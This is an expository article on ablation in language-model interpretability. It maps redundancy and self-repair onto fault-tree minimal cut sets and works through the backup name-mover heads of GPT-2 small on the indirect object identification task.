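# Testing whether parts of a language model are necessary: ablation, redundancy and minimal cut sets

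## Ablation, necessity and minimal cut sets: the ideas needed

Ablation means disabling part of a neural network and running the network without it to see what changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, use it to decide which parts matter for a given behaviour. If a language model can no longer finish a certain kind of sentence once a part is disabled, they call that part necessary for the behaviour. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, the part seems to have contributed nothing.

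That second conclusion is unsafe in any system with spare parts. A plant with two pumps keeps running when either one breaks, but that doesn't show it can run without any pumps. Reliability engineers use fault tree analysis to work out which combinations of failures bring such a system down. A minimal cut set is a combination that would no longer bring the system down if any one failure were removed from it. Spare capacity is common in language models too. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes substantial redundancy as a consistent finding of studies that ablate attention heads.

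### What there is to remove in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position, which it revises layer by layer. This running list is the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to the current one, and MLP layers (small networks in their own right) process each position separately. Both write their results into the residual stream by addition. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, write the step for the attention heads of layer $i$ as

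$$x_i \;\to\; x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the residual stream on arrival and $h_{i,j}$ is the output of head $j$. Their model, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 heads in all.

After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token. To measure a behaviour, researchers often compare two logits. For example, suppose a sentence begins with Mary and John going to a shop together and stops after "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", and the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive when the correct name has the higher logit. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of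 cases.

Removing a component is easy because the components contribute by addition. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to multiply each component's output by a switch $\xi$, set to 1 or 0, before adding it to the residual stream. Setting $\xi = 0$ deletes the contribution and leaves the trained weights unchanged. A "component" here is anything that can be switched off separately in this way, usually a head, an MLP layer or a connection between two of them.

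Deleting a component removes its direct effect, which is the part of its contribution that reaches the output without passing through later components. Later components may also behave differently, because they read the same residual stream and now receive a different input. When their change makes up for part or all of the loss, researchers call it self-repair.

### Three ways of removing it

Setting an output to zero is called zero ablation. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a kind of constant, and zeroing it would then disturb them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) takes that average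 over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. It also defines resample ablation, which replaces the output with the component's output on another, independently drawn input.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output into its reference mean and its deviation from that mean on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. So a head with a constant output that later layers need would look necessary under zero ablation and unnecessary under mean ablation. Both results are valid because the two ablations remove different things.

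The choice of reference inputs matters in the same way. For the sentences about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name appears at a given position, but not which name it is or whether it has appeared before.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer a more targeted form of resampling, which they call noising. Noising copies some of the activations from a run on a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted one is "The Louvre is in", noising disturbs whatever depends on the landmark but leaves the language and grammar of the sentence unchanged. It also tends to keep the model closer to its normal states.

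### Circuits, and what "necessary" and "sufficient" claim

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim is responsible for a behaviour. Ablation can test this claim in two ways. If ablating only the circuit removes the behaviour, the circuit was necessary. If the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated, the circuit was sufficient. Wang and colleagues define the function a circuit computes as what the model computes when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

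Heimersheim and Nanda use "sufficient" in a weaker sense, applying it to denoising, the reverse of noising, in which one copies clean activations into a corrupted run and checks whether the behaviour returns. A single late component can pass this test because its clean activation already includes the results of every earlier component that fed into it. The same component might do nothing if it were the only one left in the model. In what follows, "sufficient" means that the set still works when everything else is removed.

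The two tests can give very different results, since ablating a set of heads can ruin a behaviour even when those heads are far from able to produce it alone. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) applied both tests to the same circuits in vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on the task of saying how objects are positioned relative to one another. Each circuit consisted of the top $k$ heads ranked by causal effect. As $k$ grew, ablating the circuit removed steadily more of the behaviour. Keeping only the circuit gave a sufficiency score of zero for most values of $k$, and the score passed 0.5 only when 71 to 100% of the heads were kept.

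"Necessary" is also ambiguous when applied to a set of components. If ablating twenty heads together destroys a behaviour, the model cannot lose all twenty and still produce it, but it may be able to lose any one of them, or any ten. Fault tree analysis has separate terms for these cases.

### Fault trees

Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced fault trees in 1962, according to *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification* (2024). Ruijters and Stoelinga add in *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey of more than 150 papers, that the engineers had to analyse a ballistic missile. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran a course on the method from 1975 and in 1981 published the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, partly as the text for that course. In 2002 NASA published an updated version for aerospace, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*,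 by Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues.

The analyst starts with one undesired event, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. The causes at which the analysis stops, typically failures of single components, are called basic events. Gates connect the events in the tree, which are failures. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. In an example from Stamatelatos and colleagues, a spacecraft's power line goes dead only if both fuel cells and the battery fail, so an AND gate connects those failures to the loss of power.

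Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, use the example of a canal lock in the Dutch city of Utrecht. An underwater camera at the lock streams live video, and members of the public who see fish waiting can ring a virtual doorbell. The lock operator can also watch the stream directly. The lock fails to open for the fish if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act. The fault tree therefore has an OR gate at the top, whose inputs are the electricity failure and an AND gate that combines the two failures to act.

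None of the works named so far draws a fault tree for a language model, so the mapping here is a proposed one. The top event is the loss of a behaviour, and each basic event is the ablation of one component. An event in a fault tree either occurs or does not, so a behaviour measured by a logit difference also needs a threshold below which the behaviour counts as lost.

### A toy system

Suppose a behaviour depends on three components, with the rest of the model left intact:

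- an upstream component U, which extracts some piece of information and writes it to the residual stream;
- a primary component P, in a later layer, which turns that information into the right answer;
- a backup B, also in a later layer, which can do the same job as P.

The behaviour survives if U works and at least one of P and B works. This is the same structure as the Utrecht lock, with U corresponding to the electricity, P to the public and B to the operator.

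Write $u_i = 1$ if component $i$ is ablated and $u_i = 0$ if it is working. (The convention is the reverse of the switch $\xi$ above, so $u = 1 - \xi$.) The structure function of a fault tree gives 1 when the top event occurs and 0 when it does not. For the toy system it is

$$\Phi(u) = u_U \lor (u_P \land u_B),$$

where $\lor$ is "or" and $\land$ is "and". With three components there are eight cases:

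| Ablated | Still working | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | U, P, B | survives |
| P | U, B | survives |
| B | U, P | survives |
| U | P, B | lost |
| P, B | U | lost |
| U, P | B | lost |
| U, B | P | lost |
| U, P, B | nothing | lost |

A cut set is a set of components whose joint ablation causes the top event. The last five rows of the table are cut sets. Most of them contain unnecessary components. For example, ablating U and P causes the top event, but so does ablating U alone. A cut set is minimal if restoring any one of its components would prevent the top event. The toy system has two minimal cut sets, {U} and {P, B}. The order of a cut set is the number of components in it, so {U} has order one and {P, B} has order two.

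A path set is the counterpart of a cut set, a set of components that preserves the behaviour when everything else is ablated. In the previous section's terms, it is a sufficient circuit. The middle column of the first three rows lists the path sets, and the minimal ones are {U, P} and {U, B}.

A cut set is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a cut set, even if a smaller cut set exists. Both {U} and {P, B} are minimal, although the second has twice as many members. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines several grades of minimality for circuits. It calls this one "subset-minimal" and reserves "cardinally minimal" for a set with the fewest possible members.

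The structure function also doesn't show whether B writes the answer all the time alongside P or only once P has been removed. The table would be the same in either case, because it records only what happens when a given set is missing.

### How the two families determine each other

The minimal cut sets can be computed from the minimal path sets, and vice versa, using hitting sets. A hitting set for a family of sets shares at least one member with every set in the family, and it is minimal if no proper subset of it does the same. *The minimal hitting set generation problem* (Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona, 2016) surveys the many fields that use minimal hitting sets, including fault diagnosis.

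The minimal path sets of the toy system are {U, P} and {U, B}. A set that hits both must contain either U or both P and B. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {U} and {P, B}, which are the minimal cut sets. Conversely, a set that hits both {U} and {P, B} must contain U and at least one of P and B. The minimal hitting sets are then {U, P} and {U, B}, which are the minimal path sets.

This is true in general because a behaviour needs one intact minimal path set, and any one is enough. An ablation therefore destroys the behaviour exactly when it removes at least one component from every minimal path set. This assumes that a path set still works when other components are present alongside it. A system with this property is called coherent, or monotone, and removing more components from it never restores a lost behaviour. As long as the property holds, taking minimal hitting sets twice returns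 the original list, as Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona note for any family in which no set contains another.

Hadad and colleagues prove a closely related result for neural networks. They call a set of components a blocking set, another name for a cut set, if no circuit without any of those components reproduces the model's behaviour. If the test of whether a circuit is faithful is monotone, the smallest set containing at least one component from every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit, and the smallest set containing at least one component from every faithful circuit is a smallest blocking set. Their experiments used small image classifiers because the software that proves such properties cannot yet handle the largest models.

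This link is useful when reading ablation papers. If {U, P} has been shown to be sufficient, every cut set must contain U or P, and in a coherent system no component outside the pair can be indispensable, whatever its role in the intact model. Conversely, if {P, B} has been shown to be a cut set, every sufficient circuit must contain at least one of P and B.

### Gates drawn for success and gates drawn for failure

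The two literatures use different gates for the same arrangement, which can confuse readers who move between them. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a component and its backup as an OR gate, since either is enough for the model to work. A fault tree represents failure rather than success, so it puts the same pair under an AND gate, since both must fail before the behaviour does.

To convert one drawing into the other, let $x_i = 1 - u_i$, so that $x_i = 1$ means that component $i$ works. The condition for success in the toy system is then

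$$\varphi(x) = x_U \land (x_P \lor x_B).$$

Every "and" in the failure version has become an "or", and every "or" an "and". This is De Morgan's rule, which says that "not (P or B)" is the same as "not P and not B". Marichal (2014), in *Structure functions and minimal path sets*, uses structure functions that describe success and defines the dual of a system by $\varphi^D(x) = 1 - \varphi(1 - x)$. The minimal cut sets of a system are the minimal path sets of its dual, and vice versa. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that any algorithm for minimal cut sets will also find minimal path sets if one first swaps the AND and OR gates and replaces each failure by its absence.

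So P and B are *alternatives*, joined by OR for success and AND for failure. U and the pair of alternatives are *both required*, so they are joined by AND for success and OR for failure. A reader who sees components described as an AND gate or an OR gate first needs to know whether the inputs stand for working or for failing, because a reader who guesses wrong will mistake a backup for an indispensable part.

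### Necessity as a cut set of order one

It is now possible to say exactly what a single ablation can establish. Call a component strictly necessary if no set of components that leaves it out can sustain the behaviour. In other words, it belongs to every path set. In a coherent system, the following statements about a component $c$ are equivalent:

1. $c$ is strictly necessary.
2. $c$ belongs to every minimal path set.
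3. $\{c\}$ is a cut set by itself.

The first statement implies the second. If the second holds, ablating $c$ leaves no minimal path set intact, so the behaviour is lost and $\{c\}$ is a cut set, which is the third statement. If the third holds, the whole rest of the model cannot sustain the behaviour without $c$. By coherence, no smaller part of the rest can sustain it either, so every path set contains $c$, which is the first statement.

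In the toy system, only U passes this test. P fails it even if the intact model relies on P and never uses B. Ablating the components one at a time gives the result that U matters and P and B do not, which is wrong about P and B. Caltais and colleagues call a basic event irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal cut set, so that its failure never makes a difference in any circumstances. By this definition P and B are relevant, though not strictly necessary, while a fourth component with no part in the behaviour would be irrelevant. Single ablation with a pass-or-fail threshold cannot distinguish P and B from that fourth component. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about self-repair in *Conditional Co-Ablation*: ablating single components can underrate both the primary, because the backup covers its loss, and the backup, because it has not yet had to act.

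Ablating components one at a time finds every cut set of order one and no larger ones. A fault tree in *BFL* (2022) has four basic events, IW, H3, IT and H2, and its minimal cut sets are {IW, H3} and {IT, H2}. No single failure brings that system down, so testing one component at a time would find nothing, even though all four events are relevant. The number of combinations to test grows quickly with their size. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so finding larger cut sets requires search algorithms.

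The equivalence depends on coherence, which has to be checked for language models. Standard fault trees are always coherent, because with only AND and OR gates a second failure cannot undo the first. Ruijters and Stoelinga mention that engineers often regard a non-coherent tree as a sign of a modelling error. A trained network, however, need not be coherent. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name, and removing their contribution raises the logit difference. A behaviour that drops below its threshold after one ablation could therefore rise back above it after a second.

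Hadad and colleagues give a small example in which coherence fails outright. Six nodes receive two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the output combines them by exclusive or, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The nodes compute

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The equal pairs cancel and the output is $x_2$. Removing any one of the first five nodes makes the output wrong for some input, so single ablation marks five of the six as necessary. But $v_1$ alone computes $x_2$ correctly. Nodes $v_2$ and $v_3$ appear necessary only because each cancels the other, and removing both leaves the output correct. Single ablation therefore marks components as necessary when the behaviour does not need them, which is the opposite of its error in the toy system.

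## A worked case: removing the name-copying heads of GPT-2 small

The toy system has a close counterpart in GPT-2 small. The sentences about Mary and John belong to a task called indirect object identification (IOI). *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) recounts that researchers first discovered self-repair on this task. Later studies have repeated and extended the original ablations, and there are now enough measurements to draw only part of a fault tree.

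### The task and its circuit

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something, and John, whose name appears twice, is the subject. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates of this kind, using random names, places and objects and putting the two names in either order.

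Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. A head's label gives its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | at the second "John", look back to the first and pass on its position |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | copy information about the first "John" to the next word |
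| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | detect the repeated name by a second route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | steer the name movers away from the subject |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | lower the score of the name they look at |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | replace the name movers' contribution when those are missing |

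To find the heads that write the answer, Wang and colleagues used a technique they call path patching. They took a head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and fed it only into the direct route to the logits, holding every other head at its normal output. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head was contributing directly to the answer. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused the largest drops. They then used the same technique to find which heads influenced those three, and continued working back through the model.

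A head "attends" to earlier positions by giving each a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The name movers gave the indirect object an average weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated the output each would produce if it attended only to a single name. For all three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative name movers instead lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the penalty in training when the model's answer is wrong.

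### How the backups came to light

Each group seemed to contain several heads with the same function, so Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors.

They named eight of these heads backup name movers. They chose heads that belonged to no other group and had a direct effect above 2%, a cut-off they acknowledge is arbitrary. Only four of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend and copy much like name movers. Two others (10.2 and 11.9) attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 favors the subject, which is the wrong answer, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit.

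Both negative name movers also did less harm after the ablation, and head 10.7 began to help. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* attributes part of this change to copy suppression, in which a head lowers the score of a word that earlier heads have promoted.

### What the completeness and minimality tests required

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour and still leave out heads that matter. The backup heads are an example. Wang and colleagues write $F(C)$ for the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is working, and $F(M)$ for that of the whole model. For their 26-head circuit, $F(C)$ was 87% of $F(M)$, which was 3.56. But a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backups or negative name movers, was about as faithful, so testing the undamaged behaviour gives no reason to include the backups.

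Their completeness test asks whether the circuit and the model also respond alike to damage. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the gap

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In fault tree terms, a complete circuit has the same cut sets as the full model among its own heads, apart from cases close to the threshold. The 13-head circuit fails this test easily. After the removal of a whole group, the model often still does well because it has backups to draw on, while the small circuit has none.

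The 26-head circuit did better but didn't fully pass. It has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole groups of heads. A greedy search, which added one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Heads outside the 26 presumably explain part of the gap.

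The minimality test asks whether every head in the circuit has a reason to be there. For each head $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. So $v$ need not matter in the intact circuit, as long as it matters after some other damage. For most of the backups, Wang and colleagues chose a $K$ containing the name movers and some of the other backups. Every head in the circuit passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low bar.

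This test roughly checks whether a component is relevant, meaning that it belongs to at least one minimal cut set. The check is only rough because a 1% change in the behaviour may not take it across any threshold. Despite its name, the test doesn't identify minimal cut sets.

### Measuring the hand-off

Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 and tracked where the logit difference came from. Ablating the three name movers lowered it from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contributions of the heads changed far more:

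| | Intact | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

(The heads' contributions don't add up to the logit difference because other parts of the model contribute too.)

The eight backups tripled their contribution but made up for less than half of what the name movers had supplied. Together, the other 133 heads gained slightly more than the backups did. Those heads include the negative name movers, and given the earlier findings, some of the gain probably comes from a reduction in their negative contribution. Calling only the eight heads "the backups" therefore overstates their share of the repair.

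A rise in direct contribution doesn't prove that the behaviour depends on it. To test this, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze the eight backups at the outputs they had in the intact model, so that the backups contributed as before but could not respond to the damage. Performance fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.72. (The backups' contribution in the intact model was also 0.57, by coincidence.) The drop is about half of the 1.11 rise in their contribution, perhaps because other heads responded in turn to the freezing. Freezing eight random heads lowered performance by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The test supports a causal role for the backups but doesn't clearly distinguish them from every random set.

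The backups respond gradually as the name movers weaken, rather than switching on at some point of failure. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter instead of removing them, the average damage from then ablating one backup rose steadily from 0.047 to 0.104.

Joint ablation gives the clearest evidence of redundancy. Ablating the eleven name movers and backups one at a time produces effects that sum to 0.67, while ablating them together produces an effect of 1.30, or 1.9 times as much. The gap is even larger when the heads are ablated by group. Removing the name movers has an effect of 0.28 and removing the backups has an effect of 0.30, for a sum of 0.58. The remaining 0.72 appears only when both groups are removed.

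### Why the first measurement found a smaller drop

Wang and colleagues reported a drop of 5%, or about 0.18 from 3.56, while Gong and colleagues measured a drop of 11%. The experiments differ in at least two ways. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and 15 templates, whereas Gong and colleagues used zero ablation and a single template, on which the intact logit difference was also lower. Either change could explain the gap, and neither paper tests them separately.

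The hand-off itself appears with both mean and zero ablation. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) repeated the group ablations with each method, on four sentence frames with the names in both orders, and again found that the backups matter mainly when the name movers are missing.

Wang and colleagues also ablated the name movers inside the isolated circuit, with every head outside the 26 already ablated. There the logit difference fell from 2.62 to 2.11, a drop of 19%. This suggests that in the full model some of the repair comes from outside the circuit. (The starting value should be about 3.10 according to the 87% figure, and the paper doesn't explain the mismatch.)

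### Which of the eight are backups?

A backup can be defined as a component whose effect grows after another is removed, so each of the eight heads can be tested individually. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,000 pairs of prompts in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, replacing a head's output with its output on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. The table shows how much logit difference the model loses when each head is ablated, first in the intact model and then with the name movers already ablated. A negative number means that ablating the head increases the logit difference.

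| Head | Loss in intact model | Loss without name movers | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 10.6 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 11.9 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 9.7 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 10.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 9.0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Only the first four grow by more than 0.03. Oddly, three of the four heads that look most like name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) barely change. Head 11.2 grows the most, even though it pushes the intact model towards the wrong name.

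The outputs of heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot respond to the loss of any name mover because of where the two heads sit in the model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that they are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, so a change to those two cannot reach them. The remaining name mover, 10.0, is in a later layer. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 can therefore share work with the name movers but cannot compensate for their loss.

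The list is probably incomplete as well. Without ablating the name movers, Gong and colleagues looked for heads that are built like them but contribute little in the intact model. They found two heads outside the eight, 11.1 and 11.6. Later tests suggested that these two take part in the repair.

### A fault tree for the name movers

None of these papers includes a fault tree, so the one below is a proposed interpretation of their data. It uses the measurements by Gong and colleagues because they come from one model, one template and one kind of ablation. The intact model's logit difference is 2.57.

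| Removed together | Drop | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.28 | 2.29 |
| Backups | 0.30 | 2.27 |
| Name movers and backups | 1.30 | 1.27 |
| S-inhibition heads | 1.31 | 1.26 |
| Induction heads | 1.34 | 1.23 |

The results fall into two clusters with a wide gap between them. Suppose the behaviour counts as lost when the logit difference falls below 1.5. Any other threshold within the gap would give the same tree:

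```
Logit difference below 1.5
└── OR
    ├── S-inhibition heads ablated
    ├── induction heads ablated
    └── AND
        ├── name movers ablated
        └── backups ablated
```

Writing $u_G = 1$ if the whole of group $G$ is ablated, the structure function is

$$\Phi(u) = u_S \lor u_I \lor (u_P \land u_B),$$

with $S$ for the S-inhibition heads, $I$ for the induction heads, $P$ for the name movers and $B$ for the backups. Apart from the extra upstream group, this is the toy system.

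The circuits that Wang and colleagues isolated also support the AND gate. Their 13-head circuit performs the task with name movers and no backups. Their 26-head circuit still has a logit difference of 2.11 after losing the name movers, more than half that of the full model. If the threshold for performing the task is half the full model's logit difference, each group is enough without the other, so no head in either group is strictly necessary.

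The tree cannot include the negative name movers, because removing them helps. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, mean-ablating the two heads raised the logit difference by 2.27. Ablating them along with the three name movers left it 0.14 higher than in the intact model. Ablating the negative name movers therefore undoes the damage from ablating the name movers, which coherence rules out.

The name movers can also violate coherence. When Wang and colleagues removed heads 9.9 and 10.0 inside the isolated circuit, the logit difference fell to 1.91. When they removed 9.6 as well, it rose to 2.11. With a threshold of 2, the pair would be a cut set but all three heads together would not.

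### Which sets are cut sets, and which are untested

At a threshold of 1.5, the data from Gong and colleagues show three cut sets: the eleven name movers and backups together, the S-inhibition heads, and the induction heads. They also show that neither the name movers nor the backups are a cut set on their own.

Under a stricter definition of failure, in which the behaviour is lost only when the wrong name scores higher on average, none of the five sets in the table is a cut set. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the model still prefers the correct name on 71% of prompts without the eleven heads. However, *Mechanistic Tomography* reports a logit difference of −0.369 after removing the same heads, which means the wrong name scores higher. Whether these heads form a cut set under this definition therefore depends on the prompts and the method of ablation.

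Some sets do meet the stricter definition. Wang and colleagues found that ablating the first MLP layer alone reverses the sign of the logit difference, so it is a cut set of order one. Ablating all the later MLP layers together brings the logit difference to −1.1, though the model still performs the task when only one of them is ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, more than the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured in the intact model (and more than the 3.68 lost by ablating all 144 heads).

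None of the cut sets made of attention heads is known to be minimal. Testing for minimality requires restoring each of the eleven heads in turn, and Gong and colleagues don't report the results of doing so. If the system is coherent, every minimal cut set among the eleven must contain at least one name mover and at least one backup, because neither group is a cut set by itself. With 7 ways to choose the name movers and 255 ways to choose the backups, that leaves 1,785 possible sets.

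Published results cover only a few of these:

- **All eleven heads.** A cut set at 1.5, as above.
- **Name mover 9.9 with any one backup.** The figures from Vaidyanathan and colleagues imply a loss of at most 0.67 for any of these eight pairs, so none of them is likely to be a cut set.
- **All three name movers with one backup.** Gong and colleagues report an average extra loss of 0.10 for the backup, which would leave about 2.19. In the table from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the largest such loss for a single backup is 0.36.
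- **All three name movers with several backups.** Wang and colleagues removed backups one after another, but only inside the isolated circuit.

That last series is the best hint of where a smaller cut set might be. After removing the name movers, Wang and colleagues removed 10.10, 10.6, 10.2 and 10.1, and the logit difference fell in small steps from 2.11 to 1.37. Removing 11.2 then took it to 0.95. If failure means losing half of the starting value of 2.62, these eight heads are a cut set of the isolated circuit, and the other three backups don't have to be removed. The same may be true of the full model, but there the heads outside the circuit can help make up the loss.

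Wang, Gong, Vaidyanathan and their colleagues report no full-model result for most of the sets in between, such as two name movers with four backups. Other work may have measured some of them. *ObserverBench* (2026), which tests methods for predicting the effects of ablations, defines its ablations as sets drawn from these eleven heads and the two negative name movers.

### What single-head ablation would get wrong

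The single-head ablation results from Vaidyanathan and colleagues can be used to rank all 144 heads by how much the logit difference falls without each one. S-inhibition head 8.6 comes first, with a drop of 1.21, and induction head 5.5 is second, with 1.08. From these results alone, the name movers look unimportant. Head 10.0 is tenth, with a drop of 0.38, and 9.9 is twelfth, with 0.29. Head 9.6 is 142nd, because ablating it raises the logit difference by 0.47.

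In the intact model, the three name movers write the answer, but this reader would conclude that two of them play a minor part and that the third does harm. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues did the reverse, restoring one head's normal output at a time in a run on the sentence with unrelated names, the three name movers had the three largest effects. Restoring head 9.9 alone raised the logit difference by 2.58.

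The ranking is just as misleading about the backups. Head 9.7 ranks eleventh, one place above 9.9, although removing a name mover cannot change 9.7's output. Head 11.2 ranks 141st and looks like a good candidate for removal, but it helps once the name movers are gone. Head 10.2 ranks 29th, so a circuit made of the top 26 heads would exclude it, even though its effect grows sixfold without the name movers.

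Deleting all eleven heads in the model of Gong and colleagues leaves a measured logit difference of 1.27, below the threshold of 1.5. Adding up the single-head effects predicts 1.90, which is above the threshold, so such a reader might delete all eleven because each one seems to matter little.

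## How language models compensate for removed parts

The single-head ranking for GPT-2 small was misleading because later components changed their output after each ablation, which hid much of its effect. Researchers have since measured this response in many models and traced it to several mechanisms, only some of which involve something like a backup component.

### Measuring self-repair

The usual measure compares a component's direct effect with what the model loses without the component. To find the direct effect, one takes the vector that the component writes and calculates how much that vector alone adds to the logit of the correct next token. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then define

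$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect.

In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Ablation removes that contribution, so $\Delta\text{DE} = -0.5$. The logit falls by only 0.2, though it would fall by 0.5 if nothing else changed. Self-repair is therefore $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, meaning that changes elsewhere make up for 60% of the loss. If the logit fell by more than 0.5, self-repair would be negative, which they treat as breakage in later components.

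The formula works only for heads that directly affect the answer's logit. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small act mainly through other heads that read their output, so their direct effect is small. Ablating one of them lowers the logit by far more than its direct effect, so the formula indicates breakage even if other heads have compensated for part of the damage.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, go further and divide the repair among its sources. They use the same kind of sentence about Mary and John and ablate retrieval heads, which find the answer earlier in the prompt and raise its logit. Their accounting is

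$$H = D - R - B - N,$$

with these terms, all in logits:

- $D$ is the direct contribution that the ablated heads lose;
- $H$ is the resulting fall in the logit difference;
- $R$ is what the model regains because suppressing heads subtract less;
- $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers;
- $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream.

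Ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family as GPT-2 small, produced a total repair of 0.97 logits. The suppressing heads accounted for 0.32 of this and the other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

### Whole layers: the Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested whether self-repair occurs beyond one small model and one kind of sentence. They used a model of about 7 billion parameters, built to the design of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output with its output on other prompts.

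In "The Hydra Effect", McGrath et al. (2023) expected each ablation to weaken the model's prediction by at least as much as the layer's direct effect, because ablation removes that effect and may also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, it weakened the prediction by less. To see why, they recalculated the direct effect of every later layer after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

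In the intact model, several late MLP layers lower the logit of the model's top token, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When an ablation removed the attention output that had promoted the token, these layers lowered its logit less. In the middle of the network, this reduced erasure and the larger contribution from attention layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLP layers' share of the response grew with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 they supplied almost all of it.

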